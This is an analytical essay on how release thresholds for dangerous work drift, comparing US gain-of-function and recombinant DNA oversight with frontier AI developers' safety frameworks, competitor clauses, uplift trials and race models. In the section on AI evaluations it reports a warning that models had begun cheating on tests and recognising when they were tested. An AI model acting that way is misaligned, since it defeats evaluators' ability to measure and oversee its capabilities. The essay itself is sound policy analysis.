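# Why thresholds for withholding dangerous research relax: gain-of-function oversight and frontier AI releases

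## What a release threshold is and how it can move

A release threshold is the level of danger above which a funder declines to pay for a piece of work, a scientist or journal declines to publish it, or a company keeps it from public use. Work that is above the threshold at one time often falls below it a few months or years later. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 its health department adopted a review process that let it fund such experiments again (Congressional Research Service, *Global Pandemics*, 2025). In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for general release. On June 9 the company began selling a model of the same class to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*,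 2026).

Decision-makers may release work they once withheld because they have become more willing to accept the danger, learned that it was smaller than they had feared, found a way to contain it, or seen somebody else release much the same thing. An outsider sees the same event in each case. "Threshold drift" is a neutral name for a lasting change of this kind in what a decision-maker allows, whatever caused it.

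### Two fields that withhold work

Gain-of-function research broadly examines how an organism acquires a new property or strengthens an existing one. Mutations cause such changes in nature, and scientists can induce some of them in a laboratory. In public debate, the phrase usually means a small, controversial subset of this work: experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape existing immunity. Supporters told Congress's researchers that the work helps scientists understand how viruses evolve and prepare vaccines, drugs and surveillance. Critics answer that an accident could start the pandemic the research is meant to prevent, and that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions. The argument became public in 2011 and 2012 over studies of how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread through the air. This dispute and a series of unrelated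 accidents in government laboratories led to the funding pause of 2014. A review process called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) later replaced the pause at the health department.

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules for judging and handling severe risks from its strongest models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted a framework that September. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. Most frameworks center on a promise that if a model proves capable of something dangerous, the developer will strengthen its protections before going further, or stop. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. The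 recurring dangers are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Most of these promises remain voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework, but they can still revise it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after concluding that an upcoming model might have reached the framework's highest level of danger for cyberattacks.

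### The release rule

Four quantities are enough to describe a decision to release or withhold.

Residual risk, written R, is the expected harm that remains once the work is released with safeguards in place. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 deaths is 5 expected deaths. Developers already use the idea, though not the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires staff to assess the residual risk of a planned release in a written report on its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a corresponding term, "absolute risk", for the risk left over after the company's mitigations.

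Baseline risk, B, is the harm expected even if this decision-maker withholds the work, because others have released similar work. Marginal risk, R − B, is the harm that this particular release adds. The idea matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such a model's marginal risk is small if it only replicates abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The framework also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available, which means that B is often a guess in practice.

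Tolerance, T, is the maximum marginal risk that the decision-maker will accept. Some industries state it as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI developers did not appear to have clear limits of this sort when Koessler and colleagues looked. OpenAI has since defined "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but instead of stating an acceptable probability, it only sets a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two careful people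 could interpret that requirement quite differently, and one person's interpretation could change over time.

The rule that connects the four quantities is short:

**Release if R − B ≤ T.**

It has no separate term for benefits. Koessler and colleagues consider benefits when setting the acceptable level of risk, and the same approach works here. A funder who expects a vaccine from an experiment may reasonably set a higher T than one who expects only a journal article. A rise in tolerance is therefore not a failing in itself, but it means that someone has decided to accept more added danger than before, and that person should be able to say why.

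### Four routes from withholding to release

Suppose a piece of work has R = 5 expected deaths, nothing comparable is in circulation (B = 0), and the decision-maker's threshold is T = 2. The marginal risk of 5 exceeds the threshold, so the decision-maker withholds the work. Four kinds of change could then lead to its release.

| What changes | R | B | R − B | T | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
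| Nothing yet | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Withhold |
| New evidence lowers the estimate of R | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Release |
| Safeguards lower R itself | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Release |
| Rivals raise B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Release |
| The decision-maker raises T | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Release |

New evidence can change the estimate. Suppose the first assessors put the chance of the 5,000-death disaster at one in 1,000, and further tests show that it is one in 2,500. The estimate of expected deaths falls from 5 to 2, although the work is as dangerous as it always was. Evidence can also raise the estimate, so a decision-maker who follows it honestly will sometimes tighten the threshold.

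Safeguards reduce the danger itself. A filter that removes three-fifths of the expected harm also brings R from 5 to 2. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its June release, saying that new classifiers (separate AI systems that watch for misuse) divert requests on risky subjects to a weaker model. The amount by which a safeguard reduces harm must again be estimated, and the reduction may not last. Users who download an open-weight model can train away its protections, which raises R again when nobody can recall the model.

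A rise in B can lower the marginal risk even though the work has become no safer and no better understood. If a rival has released something similar, and people using it would cause 3 of the 5 expected deaths anyway, the marginal risk falls to 2. It falls only to the extent that the two releases enable the same harms. If the rival's product endangers people in some unrelated way, B and R both rise by 3 and the marginal risk is still 5.

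Where the harms do overlap, total risk can grow even if every developer follows the rule. Suppose two developers each have a tolerance of 2, and the first releases a model with R = 2. For the second, B is now 2, so it may release a model with R = 4. That raises the first developer's baseline to 4, so it may release a model with R = 6. After ten such releases the expected harm is 20, although each release added only 2 and neither developer raised its tolerance. The example is artificial, since real developers also improve their safeguards and regulators may step in.

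Raising T is the only route that involves a greater willingness to accept marginal risk. It is also the hardest to observe. If the tolerance is unwritten, it can change without anyone amending a document, and a decision-maker who wants to release can find a lower estimate of R instead of admitting the change. Koessler and colleagues list among the arguments against numerical risk thresholds that a fixed limit may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A stated reason for a release is therefore weak evidence of the actual one. It is stronger evidence if the new data would have persuaded somebody with no stake in the outcome, if outsiders have attacked the safeguards and failed to break them, or if the rival's work really was comparable.

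### What written rules use in place of R

Few written rules ask anyone to calculate R, because estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable. A model's capabilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds day to day. A capability threshold is a written description of a capability that, if an AI model has it, triggers stricter safeguards or a halt. Frameworks often skip the first step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many do not explicitly link the capabilities they list to their possible real-world impact, so a reader cannot work out what level of risk a threshold represents.

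OpenAI's rule on biological weapons, for example, has two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, "High", if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. Staff check for this with automated tests whose pass marks are fixed in advance, and may follow them with slower studies by experts. An internal committee then judges the evidence as a whole. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. The higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help. If a model crosses it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

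A release policy has a threshold, a test for whether a model has crossed it, and a consequence of crossing it, and a developer can change any one of these without changing the others. OpenAI changed which dangers its thresholds cover in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. A change to the test is harder to notice. If a developer raised the score that counts as crossing the threshold on automated tests, stronger models could be released without any change to the threshold's wording. OpenAI also changed the consequence, according to Fortune (2025), which reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but that under the April revision it would consider releasing even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

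That last change rests on a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer loosen its safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them. This is where B enters the written rules. To use its version of the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened, judge that loosening its own safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and from an outside trust that helps govern the company.

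Other parts of the same documents use a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because the date is fixed, a rival's release cannot bring a model back under the threshold, however common its abilities have become. But a company could relax the rule considerably just by changing the year to a later one.

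The biological rules have the same structure. P3CO applies to research that officials expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, a criterion that describes the work rather than measuring its risk. When the health department moved from the pause to P3CO, it changed both the description of the covered work and the consequence, which went from no funding to funding after a special review. The policy text alone does not show whether officials had come to think the work was safer or to accept more danger, and the same is true of an AI developer's revisions.

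### Three explanations

Observers offer three explanations for why thresholds relax. The first is better evidence. Decision-makers start out cautious because they know little, then relax as tests, experience and improved safeguards lower R or their estimate of it. The second is competition, in which rivals' releases raise B and the disadvantages of falling behind may also raise T. The third is habituation, in which repeated exposure without harm reduces concern more than the exposure justifies. Habituation can raise T directly, or it can lower the estimate of R by leading people to treat the lack of past harm as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

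## The view that thresholds relax because evidence improves

### The argument from initial caution

Suppose that 100 new technologies frighten the scientists who work on them, that 80 are harmless, and that nobody can yet tell which. A regulator can either allow all 100 at once, which leads to 20 disasters, or hold them all back until tests have sorted them, which leads to 100 delays, 80 of them unnecessary in hindsight. If a disaster is more than five times as bad as a delay, holding everything back is the better policy, and the regulator will relax the rule 80 times as the results come in. Someone who only counted the decisions would see the regulator relax the rule in four cases out of five and might suspect lobbying or fatigue, even though the regulator had made no mistake.

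LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee that oversaw early genetic engineering in the United States, defended its strict first rules in much this way. He did so in the foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the time. Walters granted that the research turned out to pose no unique dangers, but argued that caution was prudent because scientists in 1973 or 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm it might do. He estimated that the caution caused a delay of two or three years at most.

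The argument justifies only some relaxations. A regulator who estimates a 20% chance of danger for each technology but expects testing to lower that estimate on average should have started with a lower one. Honest, conclusive testing of 100 such technologies should lower the estimate to zero for about 80 and raise it to 100% for about 20, so the average stays at 20%. Better evidence should therefore leave some bans in place and make others stricter.

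Real tests make mistakes too. If a test clears 95% of 80 harmless technologies and wrongly clears 10% of 20 dangerous ones, it lets through 78 technologies, 2 of them dangerous. A weary regulator who allowed 78 at random would let through about 16 dangerous ones. Both regulators relax the same number of rules, so that number is almost no guide to whether either of them learned anything. To judge that, one has to look at what each regulator found out before each decision.

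### The recombinant DNA rules

The best historical case for the learning view is recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes from one species into the cells of another. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus was known to cause tumors in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Nobody could show whether the experiment was dangerous or safe.

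In 1974, Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. In terms of the release rule, the letter gave two acceptable reasons for lifting the moratorium, a lower estimate of R or safeguards that lowered R itself, and did not mention competition.

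In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and recommended that most of the experiments go ahead under containment. The containment would be partly physical, using special rooms, equipment and working practices, and partly biological, using organisms with little ability to survive outside a laboratory. The NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in the summer of 1976. It prohibited some experiments and assigned the others to levels of containment, which ranged from the standards of an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through glove ports.

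Bernard Talbot, who was deputy director of one of the agency's institutes, recounts the next step in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The strain does not settle in a healthy intestine, and where researchers had checked, modified bacteria tended to lose out to their unmodified relatives. These findings addressed Pollack's worry about a gut bacterium carrying tumor genes into the population.

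In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment it required for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous classes. It consulted the public on these changes, mailing a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people, receiving 170 responses and holding a public hearing. The proposal explained why the agency had accepted some changes and rejected others. The NIH also enlarged its advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or public health. It then amended the guidelines about every three months, and by August 1982 it had exempted many more classes of experiment and dropped much of the requirement for prior approval.

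Some evidence comes from people with no stake in the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted higher-containment recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. The members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew nothing about the subject beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Their recommendation supports the strict rules of 1976 but not the loosening that followed.

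### Evidence or interests

The historian of science Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), rejects the view that the rules changed because scientists learned more. She argues that social interests determined the outcome and that the technical problems were never resolved. The interests she lists include national governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms and the scientists themselves.

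Commercial stakes arose early. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, helped found Genentech in 1976. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, breached the new safety rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. Yi finds that by the late 1970s complaints about regulation and patents were increasingly displacing worries about safety. Wright's book *Molecular Politics* has a section on the "cloning gold rush" of 1979 to 1982, when the NIH kept cutting its requirements.

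Wright also questions how scientists produced the reassuring evidence. Grist, an environmental magazine, reported on a transcript she found in an MIT archive. At the 1976 meeting it records, virologists planned a test of whether bacteria carrying a gene from a tumor virus could give animals tumors. They chose weakened bacteria over strains more likely to cause an infection, and some gave political reasons for the choice. "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology," one said. Some test animals still developed tumors, according to Grist, but the NIH presented the research as safe at a 1979 press conference.

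The Grist article is a secondhand polemic that does not give the number of animals affected or explain how they were exposed. The choice of bacteria is also easier to defend than the article suggests. If the rules require laboratories to use weakened strains, a test on weakened strains estimates the risk that those laboratories pose. But such a test cannot justify relaxing the rules for hardier organisms. A planner who avoids testing the worst case for fear of regulation has already decided which result they want.

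British scientists had the same evidence as American ones, but British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978, so evidence alone does not explain the difference. Britain's advisory committee included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. The two countries' policies became similar again once worries about international competitiveness had grown. Walters noted that several industrialized countries relaxed their rules roughly in parallel, but that would happen whether they shared the evidence or feared losing the same industry to one another.

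Researchers' interests alone do not easily explain why the rules were relaxed. Some of the organizers of Asilomar, who had halted their own experiments in 1974, were proposing by 1980 or 1981 to make the remaining guidelines voluntary. They had wanted to do research just as much in 1974, so something else had changed their minds. The Falmouth findings are a good candidate, and the growing money in the field is another. The NIH relaxed the rules further but kept them mandatory for the institutions it funded.

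The Falmouth workshop came a year and a half before the first big revision and gave a specific biological reason to relax the rules for K-12. But the NIH did not issue a plan for a program of risk-assessment experiments until 1979, after it had already lowered containment across the board. This order of events suggests that learning accounts well for the direction of the change but less well for the speed and breadth of the loosening after 1978, which Wright's explanation fits better.

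### How little a quiet record proves

Talbot also argued, more simply, that by 1983 nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard, even though thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones over more than ten years. People often defend a relaxed threshold this way, but the argument is weaker than it sounds.

If ten laboratories each run a kind of project for ten years without an accident, the record covers 100 accident-free project-years. If the chance of an accident in any one project-year is p, the chance of no accident in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is just under 0.03, so the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate, the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible given the record, is about 3%. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper bound after n accident-free project-years is roughly 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the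 rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 accident-free project-years.

The same record can help us compare two guesses about the true rate. The probability of 100 quiet years in a row is about 90% if the rate is one in 1,000 a year, and about 37% if it is one in 100. The record therefore favors the lower rate by about 2.5 to 1. Someone who initially thought the higher rate was four times as likely as the lower one should still think it about 1.6 times as likely after 100 quiet years. It would take about 330 quiet years for the record to favor the lower rate by 20 to 1.

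The difference between the two rates matters greatly when an accident could be very large. If an accident would kill 5,000 people, the rates imply 5 and 50 expected deaths per project-year. Those figures give a funder quite different values of R, and a hundred project-years of observation hardly helps in choosing between them.

These calculations are also optimistic, because they assume that somebody would notice every accident. If half go unnoticed, the upper bound after 100 quiet years doubles to about 6%. They also assume that the work stays the same, but relaxing a threshold changes the work. Ten quiet years under strict containment don't show that the experiments the old rules prohibited would be safe.

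Pooling data from many laboratories does not remove the problem either. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories work for ten years without an accident. The bound for each laboratory is then about 0.03% a year, but the bound for all 1,000 together is still 30% a year, or roughly one accident every three years, because the group as a whole has been observed for only ten years.

The Falmouth evidence was better than a record of years without accidents because it concerned how accidents could happen. If a strain cannot live in the gut, whole classes of accident become implausible, and researchers can learn this without thousands of years of observation. A formal study of how accidents could happen, such as the risk-benefit study of gain-of-function research that the US government received in 2016, can therefore in principle justify more than a count of uneventful years.

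### Why the evidence on AI arrives late

Instead of waiting, AI developers can quickly test a model with biology questions or hacking exercises. Failure is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone make one. Once a model passes, developers lose that reassurance and have no equally quick way to replace it. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. However, a pass was not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

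Cyberattack tests have the same problem. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), evaluators described models that score so highly on routine tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them. Harder tests are expensive. One evaluation company wanted to use undisclosed software flaws and found that a single one could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Some testers were getting days with a new model, down from weeks. A former METR researcher warned that models had begun to cheat on tests and to recognize when they were being tested.

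Developers want to know whether a model would help a person do something dangerous in a real laboratory, and the direct way to find out is to give the model to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do, not what a member of the public could get out of them.

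The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together represented the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless substitute. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the main results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range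 from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial can't establish that AI gave novices no help, because only nine of 153 participants finished. A record without incidents is weak evidence of safety for much the same reason. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The pooled estimate is more useful, and it makes a very large effect unlikely for mid-2025 models used by people with four hours' training in using them. The researchers warn against treating it as a worst case.

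Trials on a computer had quite different results. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets where the comparison was possible. The models often did better on their own than novices did with them, which suggests that the participants were not using the models to their full ability.

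*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that considers both trials, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. Other studies do little to settle the matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory pilots from 2025, with 8 and 10 participants. The smaller pilot found no evidence that AI helped. The larger pilot's results favored the AI group, but it had too few participants to be conclusive.

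The gap between performance on screen and performance in the lab would be reassuring if it came from a lack of hands-on skill. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily get from text, and participants in both groups of the Hong trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. A 2026 model got the examples they highlight right. Some of what looked like a lasting barrier was therefore a weakness of 2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues published this finding in November 2026, more than a year after the trial ended.

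OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the study's eight weeks, so the researchers had to add both models partway through. The results appeared the following February. Anthropic, which had supported a long laboratory trial, called the results of such studies ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time a study is finished.

The comparison with recombinant DNA fails here. K-12 was the same organism in 1982 as in 1977, so each new study added to the last. But a finding about one AI model carries over to its successor only if there is reason to think the successor is no more capable, and developers build successors to be more capable.

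Smaller trials can keep pace with model releases, but they provide weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a test of whether an early version of the company's Beam model helped novices plan a biological attack more than a rival's model, Kimi K3, did. The test involved no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Comparing Beam with a rival also gives information about marginal risk, R − B, but doesn't show how large R is. Reflection's laboratory trials, meant for more capable models, were still at an early stage.

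By the argument from initial caution, a developer in this position should stay strict until it has the evidence. Anthropic did apply its stricter safeguards to models that might have crossed its biological threshold, without waiting for proof that they had. It also cited the ambiguity of the evidence as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

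## The view that competition lowers thresholds

Competition, as well as ambiguous evidence, led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. The news site Semafor reported in February 2026 that an executive at the company saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competitors can loosen release decisions in three ways. Each new competitor is another party that may decide to release. Whatever competitors release raises the baseline risk, B. Developers also risk losing to them by being cautious, which can raise tolerance, T.

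### The least cautious actor decides

Suppose several laboratories can each produce the same dangerous result, and each would independently withhold it with probability 0.9. The probability that all of them withhold it is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for five laboratories and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 for ten. A single release makes the result public, so the group's threshold is in practice that of its least cautious member. This threshold can fall as the technique gets cheaper and more laboratories master it, even if no laboratory becomes less cautious.

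Dangerous research can get out even when everyone involved has good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a team of HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread widely.

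In the model of the unilateralist's curse, N agents all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can carry out a project alone. The project has the same true value V whoever carries it out. Each agent estimates V with an independent random error that averages zero, and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but the outcome depends on the highest one. If V is negative, each agent has some probability p of mistaking it for positive, so the probability that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For example, if V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. At least one agent then wrongly goes ahead about half the time when there are four agents, and 82% of the time when there are ten.

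The assumption of independent errors probably overstates the problem. AI developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. If ten developers always reached the same verdict, the chance that all of them withheld would stay at 0.9. The real figure should be between 0.35 and 0.9.

Agents who understand the unilateralist's curse can also correct for it. An agent's decision to go ahead matters only if everyone else has held back, so it should estimate the project's value assuming that everyone else judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for a case where good and bad projects are equally common. With two agents, each should act only if it estimates the value at above 0.54, and with four agents only if it estimates the value at above 1. So as long as nobody has released, a developer with more rivals should be stricter. The forum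 post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to the group in such cases. They consider the objection that much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, and reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

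### Small additions to a rising baseline

The first release raises B, which changes everyone else's calculation. By January 2025, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was broad agreement that the risks of open-weight models should be judged against existing alternatives. This is sensible for any single decision, but total risk can still climb, as in the earlier example of two developers who kept building on each other's releases.

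Total risk also grows faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, it rises by about 10%, as the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* points out. A developer can also easily get around a limit on each release by splitting an increase that exceeds it into several smaller ones. The post suggests that a limit on how much risk a developer may add in a given period would make more sense, but its author had not seen anyone propose one.

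The total does not have to climb this way. If a second model only gives the same people the same dangerous help as the first, it adds almost nothing, and ten such models are hardly worse than one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) explains why additional models often do add risk. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use a poorly guarded model, so a second popular one adds harm even if it has no new capabilities. Two models with slightly different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

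A developer that wants to match a rival's safeguards also has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how much total risk would rise if the developer loosened its own protections. Companies find the first two judgments difficult even for their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards secret. A company that underestimates a rival's protections may weaken its own to match, and the next company may take that weakened standard as its baseline. Williams and colleagues write that increases in risk too small to notice could accumulate, or that one defector could lead many companies to loosen their safeguards at once.

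They found few parallels in other industries. An airline would be very unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe as the old. AI developers who reason from marginal risk instead treat the existing level of risk as a baseline to which they may add.

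OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025 shows why comparing a new model with those already available is a poor measure of overall danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other companies' open-weight models did about as well, so by this measure OpenAI was adding little to what people could already download. But that comparison would have been just as reassuring if all the models had been far more dangerous. The best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, although it tested only knowledge, and laboratory trials have been less alarming.

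Some proposed rules would relax automatically as the best models improve. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive checks for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light checks for those well below them. A developer could therefore move an unchanged model into a lighter category by waiting for closed models to improve.

A fixed baseline prevents this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline that excludes modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The paper warns that if the baseline keeps moving, every model may look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says a fixed baseline could handicap a company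 if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

### The cost of coming second

A company that fears this handicap may accept more risk than it would without rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

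Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ/(en) is at least 1. Because n is the number of teams, more competitors mean fewer precautions. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous, but cutting precautions improves its chances just as much as in a smaller field.

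The following chances of disaster come from the paper's formulas, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. With five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals', halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

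The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, which include a single prize and precautions that always slow a team down. In reality, safety can also attract customers and staff, as Williams and colleagues note. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that an advantage to moving first can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay a release to learn from their rivals' experiments. The race model is best read as an explanation of how a team that dislikes risk can end up accepting a lot of it. Teams in the model raise T because they would lose the prize if they kept it low, not because they have learned that the technology is safer.

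Differences between companies' written rules add to the pressure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, observe that companies describe dangerous capabilities so differently that outsiders can hardly compare the descriptions. A company can then adopt a weaker threshold while claiming to be about as careful as everyone else, which puts pressure on its rivals to match it. This is an argument for common minimum thresholds, though antitrust law complicates any agreement among competitors.

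### Priority and national rivalry

Biologists often compete for credit because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, science honors originality and being first. A biologist who delays an experiment for a safety review may lose most of the credit to a colleague who doesn't wait, much as a company that delays may lose its market. The team that broke the recombinant DNA rules in the race to clone the insulin gene had both scientific and commercial reasons to hurry.

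A rule that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of holding back. Nobody fell behind by honoring the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, because everyone was supposed to stop at once, and it held until the Asilomar meeting. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for material that was especially easy to misuse. An author rejected by one journal in the group could not count on another member to accept the paper, though a journal outside the group could still have published it.

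Biologists also argue from marginal risk. Williams and colleagues mention that if several laboratories already work with a virus, reviewers may think one more adds little danger, although biology has much stricter oversight than AI. The argument is stronger for publications than for experiments, because a second paper with the same instructions may add almost no risk, but a second laboratory that grows the virus adds its own chance of a leak. If ten laboratories each have a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%.

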